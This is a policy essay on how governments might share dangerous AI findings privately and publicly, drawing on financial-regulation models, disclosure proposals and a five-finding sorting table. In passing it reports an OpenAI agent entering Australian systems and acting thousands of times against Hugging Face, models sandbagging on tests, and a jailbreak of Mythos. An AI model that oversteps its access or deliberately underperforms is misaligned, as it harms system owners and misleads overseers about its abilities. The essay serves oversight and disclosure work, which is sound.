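On September 10, 2026, OpenAI notified the Australian government of an incident involving one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The agent's access dated from June, and OpenAI had known about it since August. Australia learned of it at least 72 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on the exact dates.

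OpenAI eventually used a private route to government, but it could decide for itself when to do so. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI would have missed a five-day deadline even if it had found out on August 31, but it would have met California's 15-day deadline if it had found out on August 26 or later.

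Neither rule would have helped Australia directly, because the European reports go to the AI Office and the Californian ones go to the state. The Australian incident also might not have met California's definition. A company can meet every deadline in both places even if nobody tells the country whose systems its agent entered.

A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware also does not shorten the delay between June and August, and it may give a company a small reason not to look closely. To shorten that part of the delay, a rule would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do and keep records that someone else can check.

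Companies will object that they need time to investigate, and a hasty notice can be wrong. The EU's code sensibly allows for this with a brief first report and fuller ones later. An Australian official who received two uncertain paragraphs in August could at least have told her staff to save the access logs from June.

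## Designing a private channel for AI findings

The most detailed plan for a private channel predates Mythos by almost two years. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts and proposes that one US government office collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to people who can defend against them. The idea comes from how security researchers handle software flaws. A "finder," such as a company's testing team or an outside researcher, would report to the office. Its staff would judge how serious the report is and send it to a working group for that kind of risk. A group on biological threats might include health officials, AI companies and the firms that make DNA to order.

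The purpose is to give these defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get hold of a model that has it.

In their cyber scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The office alerts CISA, the company tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses to fix. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. The first half of this scenario roughly happened with Mythos, but no such office existed, and Anthropic and the White House worked out who should have access as they went along.

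O'Brien and colleagues thought the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is cheap, but at 1,000 reports a year each person would get a new one about every four working days, which leaves little time to check a claim about a pathogen. When they wrote, an executive order already required AI companies to report some test results to the Commerce Department. They wanted Congress to strengthen this duty, but President Trump later revoked the order.

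### What the newer proposals add

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, builds on this plan and borrows from bank regulation. The office would look for patterns across companies, for example when the same trick for getting around safeguards works on models from two or more labs within a short period. No single lab could see such a pattern, much as nobody connected the warning signs before the 2008 financial crisis. This is probably the best argument for sending reports to one place. Since the federal agencies that might run the office can't currently require reports, Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

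Mehta also wants to score how much damage each model could do, by multiplying the computing power used to train it by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.4 gets 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. If every model became twice as autonomous and reached twice as many people, this one would still score 20.

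The IMF's ratings of advanced economies had the same flaw. Mehta considers the changing standard an advantage. Mehta would also monitor benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities, which should catch some of what the score misses.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a center where AI companies and intelligence agencies would share secrets with each other. Companies know how people misuse their models, and intelligence agencies know which weapons hostile groups are trying to build, but neither can fully understand the threat alone. The center would have classified computers and security-cleared staff from both sides. It would begin with biological risks, because government and industry already have better ways to share information about cyberattacks.

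In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of CISA makes the proposal that most resembles the Early Warning Exercise. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents and ask what they should do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response.

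This arrangement would fix two of the exercise's worst faults, because there would be a document and somebody would have to decide what to do about it. But if the council considers worst-case scenarios every week, its readers may stop being alarmed fairly soon. The companies' representatives would also have to be frank about their own failures in front of competitors, which finance ministers have found difficult.

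Others have proposed an AI counterpart to the FSB itself. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board to work with national authorities on protecting geopolitical stability from rapid change caused by AI. SCSP, an American think tank, suggested a G20 forum called FAIRR, which would develop standards for national regulators to adopt on their own. A volume from Microsoft includes the FSB, alongside nuclear, aviation and climate bodies, as a possible model for governing AI. These proposals are modelled mainly on how the FSB coordinates regulators, and less on its half of the confidential briefing.

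### Where the financial model stops working

A closed meeting about AI would have some value. On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic take down Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's restrictions). It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of standard procedures and a shared set of facts. Officials and engineers who had already argued through a few such cases in private might have resolved this one in less than 18 days.

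However, an AI finding does harm differently from a financial warning. A warning about pension funds can start a sell-off even if it is wrong and contains no technical detail. An AI finding is usually dangerous only if it is correct and specific enough for someone to use.

This makes it easier to warn the public about AI than about a weak bank. Officials can say that a model helps novices with part of making a weapon without explaining which part or how it helps. The exception is a conclusion that would help attackers find a weakness, as naming the weak encryption systems might have done.

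It also makes mistakes about details worse. A government can stop a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, but it can't withdraw a published recipe. Mehta similarly argues that if AI systems get out of control, there is no lender of last resort to limit the damage afterward.

Finance ministers are also the wrong audience for many AI findings. They have some influence over the banks in their countries, at least through a regulator, but a software flaw needs the attention of whoever maintains the software, who may be a volunteer in another country. A dangerous model may belong to a private company or to a rival state that won't take instructions from anyone at the meeting.

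The timetable is also a problem. The former CISA head notes that OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI took several days to realize its agents were responsible. If the channel relied on a twice-yearly meeting, a finding that turned up at a random time would wait about 90 days, on average, for the next session. Meanwhile, an attacker might find the same flaw independently. The table shows how likely this is for two invented daily chances of discovery.

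| Days the flaw stays unfixed | Found first, if the chance is 0.5% a day | Found first, if the chance is 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 13% |
| 60 | 26% | 70% |
| 90 | 36% | 84% |
| 180 | 59% | 97% |

Almost no AI flaw should wait for a ministers' meeting, so urgent findings need a separate channel that is open every day. Ministers could still usefully meet twice a year to discuss slower problems, such as whether their governments could cope if AI improved much faster than expected.

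### Sorting five findings

Suppose a government testing institute makes five findings in the same month. The dates and periods below are suggestions, and professionals in software repair or laboratory security might well choose others.

| Finding | Who hears first | How long details stay secret | What the public hears | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software has a serious flaw and no fix | The software's maintainers and the national cyber agency, the same day | Until a fix is available, normally within 60 days | At once, that models can find such flaws; with the fix, which software to update | Attackers could use the details, and the name would help them search |
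| A model gives novices usable help with making a pathogen | The developer and a small biosecurity team, the same day | No fixed date, but a review every year | Within two weeks, which model it is, roughly what it can do and what the developer has changed | The details could help someone make a weapon |
| A company's model failed a safety test, and the company released it anyway | The company and its regulator | Two weeks, so that the company can correct mistakes | The company's name, the test and the result | None, apart from checking the facts |
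| A widely used test for dangerous capabilities is unreliable | Every developer and institute that uses it, the same day | No delay, except for the test questions | Within days, what is wrong and which results are in doubt | Future models could learn the questions |
| Capabilities will probably grow much faster than governments expect | Ministers and the public, the same day | No delay, except for companies' confidential figures | The forecast, the reasoning and how uncertain it is | The figures include trade secrets |

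The payment software is the only case in which the institute should temporarily withhold a specific conclusion. If it announced that a particular product had a severe flaw, attackers would search that product for it, perhaps with the same model. The institute can still publish the general conclusion, as Andrew Bailey did in August. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports his warning that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of an attack. Such a warning gives a bank enough reason to hire more people to install updates. The 60-day limit roughly matches the two months that PHP's developers and their partners took.

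The biological finding has no equivalent of a software update. A developer can restrict its own model in a day, but better screening of DNA orders takes much longer, and somebody may build another model with the same ability. The method should therefore stay secret for as long as it remains useful to an attacker, but the conclusion need not. Hersman cites a published 2025 benchmark on which models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The benchmark tests knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but the result gives governments important information without explaining how to make one.

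Disclosure is harder if anyone can download the model. The developer can't recall the copies, so naming the model publicly would tell would-be poisoners which one to get. The institute could say that at least one freely available model has the ability and give the name only to biosecurity officials and DNA companies. This would unfairly put all the developers of harmless models under suspicion, but naming the model publicly seems worse.

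The company that failed its safety test will say that publication could destroy its business. A sound bank could make that argument with more justification. A company whose customers leave because its model really did fail a test is losing them for a good reason. (If the failure involved a working jailbreak, the institute should withhold the exact wording until the company has fixed it, but the public can still learn that the safeguards failed.)

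AI companies have borrowed so much that a bad result could conceivably hurt their lenders too. That might justify telling financial supervisors a day or two before publishing it. A longer delay would mostly give people with inside knowledge time to sell their shares.

The unreliable test shows why embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, even for a public body. Mehta cites research showing that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognize, which researchers call sandbagging. If the institute finds that models can do this on its own test and says nothing, other developers will go on releasing models because they passed it. The IMF withstood a similar embarrassment when its economists published the failure of their own financial crisis model.

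A forecast of rapid growth is the closest of the five to what ministers hear in the Early Warning Exercise. It could also do some harm, because a government that expects its rivals to leap ahead may hurry its own companies along and neglect safety. But keeping the forecast secret wouldn't prevent this when the heads of AI companies make similar ones publicly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence is "probably only a few short years away," according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. A minister who has heard the institute's version only in private will also find it hard to explain to parliament why she needs money to prepare.

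Hazard is therefore a good reason to withhold details and only occasionally a reason to withhold the conclusion. Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding either.

### Rules for the channel, and their costs

Choosing recipients by type of risk keeps warnings away from people who can't act on them, including most finance ministers. But somebody has to draw up the lists in advance, and a new kind of danger may not fit any of them. O'Brien and colleagues found that no US agency was clearly responsible for the risk of a model acting on its own or deceiving people. They proposed that the central office handle such findings until it found a suitable agency to take them over.

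Someone should write down each warning. The American bank chiefs have little evidence of what the Treasury told them, and a written record would have helped. The record should include the finding, the date, the recipients and what the sender asked them to do. It should leave out the discussion, so that people don't become as guarded as they did at the Federal Reserve. Thieves may try to steal written records and lawyers may demand them, so the institute should store any dangerous method separately and let fewer people see it.

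A deadline for responding is meant to prevent the most common failure, which is that people hear a warning and don't act on it. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) complained in a short memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, that no agency had clear responsibility for responding to particular AI threats. American law already sets deadlines for some reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident, and federal guidelines give agencies one hour. But these deadlines apply only to reporting, so a warning can arrive on time and still get no response.

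The recipient of a warning might have three days to acknowledge it and 30 to act or explain why not. For an urgent software flaw, the sender could ask for an answer in 24 hours. But people who face penalties for silence tend to report everything, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that this would swamp the office. Requiring an answer only when a warning recommends something specific, as the ESRB does, could limit the paperwork.

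Officials also need a reason to stop keeping secrets, because leaving a document classified takes little effort, while releasing it takes work and might turn out to be a mistake. Hersman wants classification levels to drop automatically over time, and wants analysts to prepare less secret versions that more people can read. But the scheduled date could arrive before the problem a document describes has been fixed. Officials should therefore be able to request an extension, provided they record the reason and get a signature from someone outside their agency. For biological methods, the yearly review should decide whether to release anything at all.

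A public count would let outsiders judge whether the channel works, which they can't do for the Early Warning Exercise. Each year the office could publish how many warnings it sent, how many recipients answered on time and how many conclusions were still secret after their deadline. But small counts can reveal confidential details. If the office announced a single biological warning in March, journalists would soon ask which company had changed its model that month. Yearly totals in broad categories would be safer.

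Somebody independent has to read the file to judge whether an official withheld a warning because it was dangerous or because it was awkward, which can't be determined from numbers alone. The IMF's evaluators have reviewed its confidential presentations in this way, though these are easier to guard than instructions for making a virus. Mehta proposes an oversight board with seats for AI companies and civil society. The companies probably shouldn't have seats, because they would be reading warnings about themselves and their competitors. It will also be hard to find reviewers who understand the findings and have never worked for one of these companies.

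A private channel could easily overlook countries without AI developers. Bailey's August letter said that many countries had no system for managing the arrival of advanced models, and the US government at one point restricted Mythos to American nationals, The Straits Times reported. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the United States could share warnings with its closest intelligence partners, with other countries one at a time, or through groups that control the spread of weapons. Most governments would still depend on US officials to include them.

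A better starting point is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names as a model for reporting AI dangers across borders. Countries adopted the convention after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state where an accident happens to promptly notify any state that the radiation may reach. A similar duty to tell countries about AI intrusions would not give them information they could use as a weapon, and it would have helped Australia, which waited weeks to hear that an OpenAI agent had been in its systems.

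Findings about dangerous capabilities need to be shared more carefully. A small country usually needs the software update and some help installing it, but not a description of the flaw. It should get the update at the same time as everybody else, with a plain statement of how urgent the problem is. Its government would have to trust people it can't check, which is a drawback, but it would be better informed than it is now.

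### Leaks, spies and convenient silence

AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared leaks from government, and the fear is reasonable. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, a group of ten would leak about one secret in ten, and a group of eighty, roughly the number at the Early Warning Exercise, would leak more than half. That is a strong reason not to discuss hazardous details in a large meeting. It is a weak objection to a channel that sends the method to ten people and the conclusion to everyone, because officials would only have to keep the method secret.

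Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who reports it may be admitting to an offense. Sending a finding about weapons to the wrong recipient can break export rules. Hersman therefore wants legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a firewall that stops regulators from using the information companies hand over to punish them.

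A firewall between the channel and regulators is sensible when a company reports a suspicious customer. But it would also let a company that had failed a safety test report the failure in private and then tell the regulator that the information was off limits. The firewall should therefore cover hazardous details and reports about outsiders, but it should not protect a company from the consequences of its own conduct. Some companies will report less as a result, though testers with their own access to the models would provide part of the missing information.

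Companies could capture the channel in subtler ways, since they have most of the findings and employ most of the experts. According to The Next Web, Hassabis wants a standards body funded mostly by companies, with a board dominated by independent experts. He modeled it on FINRA, an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body might be good at running tests, but it would be a poor choice to decide which bad results the public should see, because the companies funding it would have a reason to hide them. Mehta would make regulators wait before taking jobs at AI companies, disclose their private meetings, and employ enough technical staff to check what the companies tell them. All of this is worth doing, though the salaries at AI companies will make hiring those staff expensive.

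The military objection is harder to answer. A government that learns of a flaw in software its rivals use may prefer to exploit it. Hersman says the center should stay clear of foreign intelligence collection, but she would also bring in expertise from the National Security Agency and the CIA, which collect it. Officers from those agencies would still know what they had read when they returned. Mehta worries more generally that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or force them to build backdoors into their products. The suggested remedies are legal limits on what officials may do with the reports, as little sensitive data as possible, and an expiry date for the system unless legislators renew it.

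The safest course is to send the flaw to the software's maintainers before any intelligence agency sees it, and to start the 60 days at once. An agency could still misuse the flaw, but only until the update arrived. Rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, should exchange news of incidents and repairs, but not methods of attack. Repairs are safe to share because a Chinese hospital that installs an American software update doesn't threaten anyone.

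Private warnings may also become an excuse for saying nothing in public. A company can tell journalists that it has informed the authorities, and a minister can say that she knows about the matter but can't comment. Both statements would be true, and together they could hide a serious problem for years. Secrecy about a few dangerous details can easily spread to the whole subject, because refusing all questions is simpler than working out which ones are safe to answer.

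To prevent this, the institute could write the public version alongside the private warning, before anyone can object. Officials who wanted to withhold the conclusion as well as the details would have to give the outside reviewer a written reason and a date when the restriction would end. The rules themselves should be public. Aspen Digital makes this argument about early access to powerful cyber models, since publishing who is eligible and on what terms would not reveal anything an attacker could use.

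If the publication date passed and the agency was still keeping the conclusion secret without a good reason, the reviewer could announce that a warning was overdue and name the agency. The announcement might alarm people more than the warning itself, so officials would have a strong incentive to publish on time.
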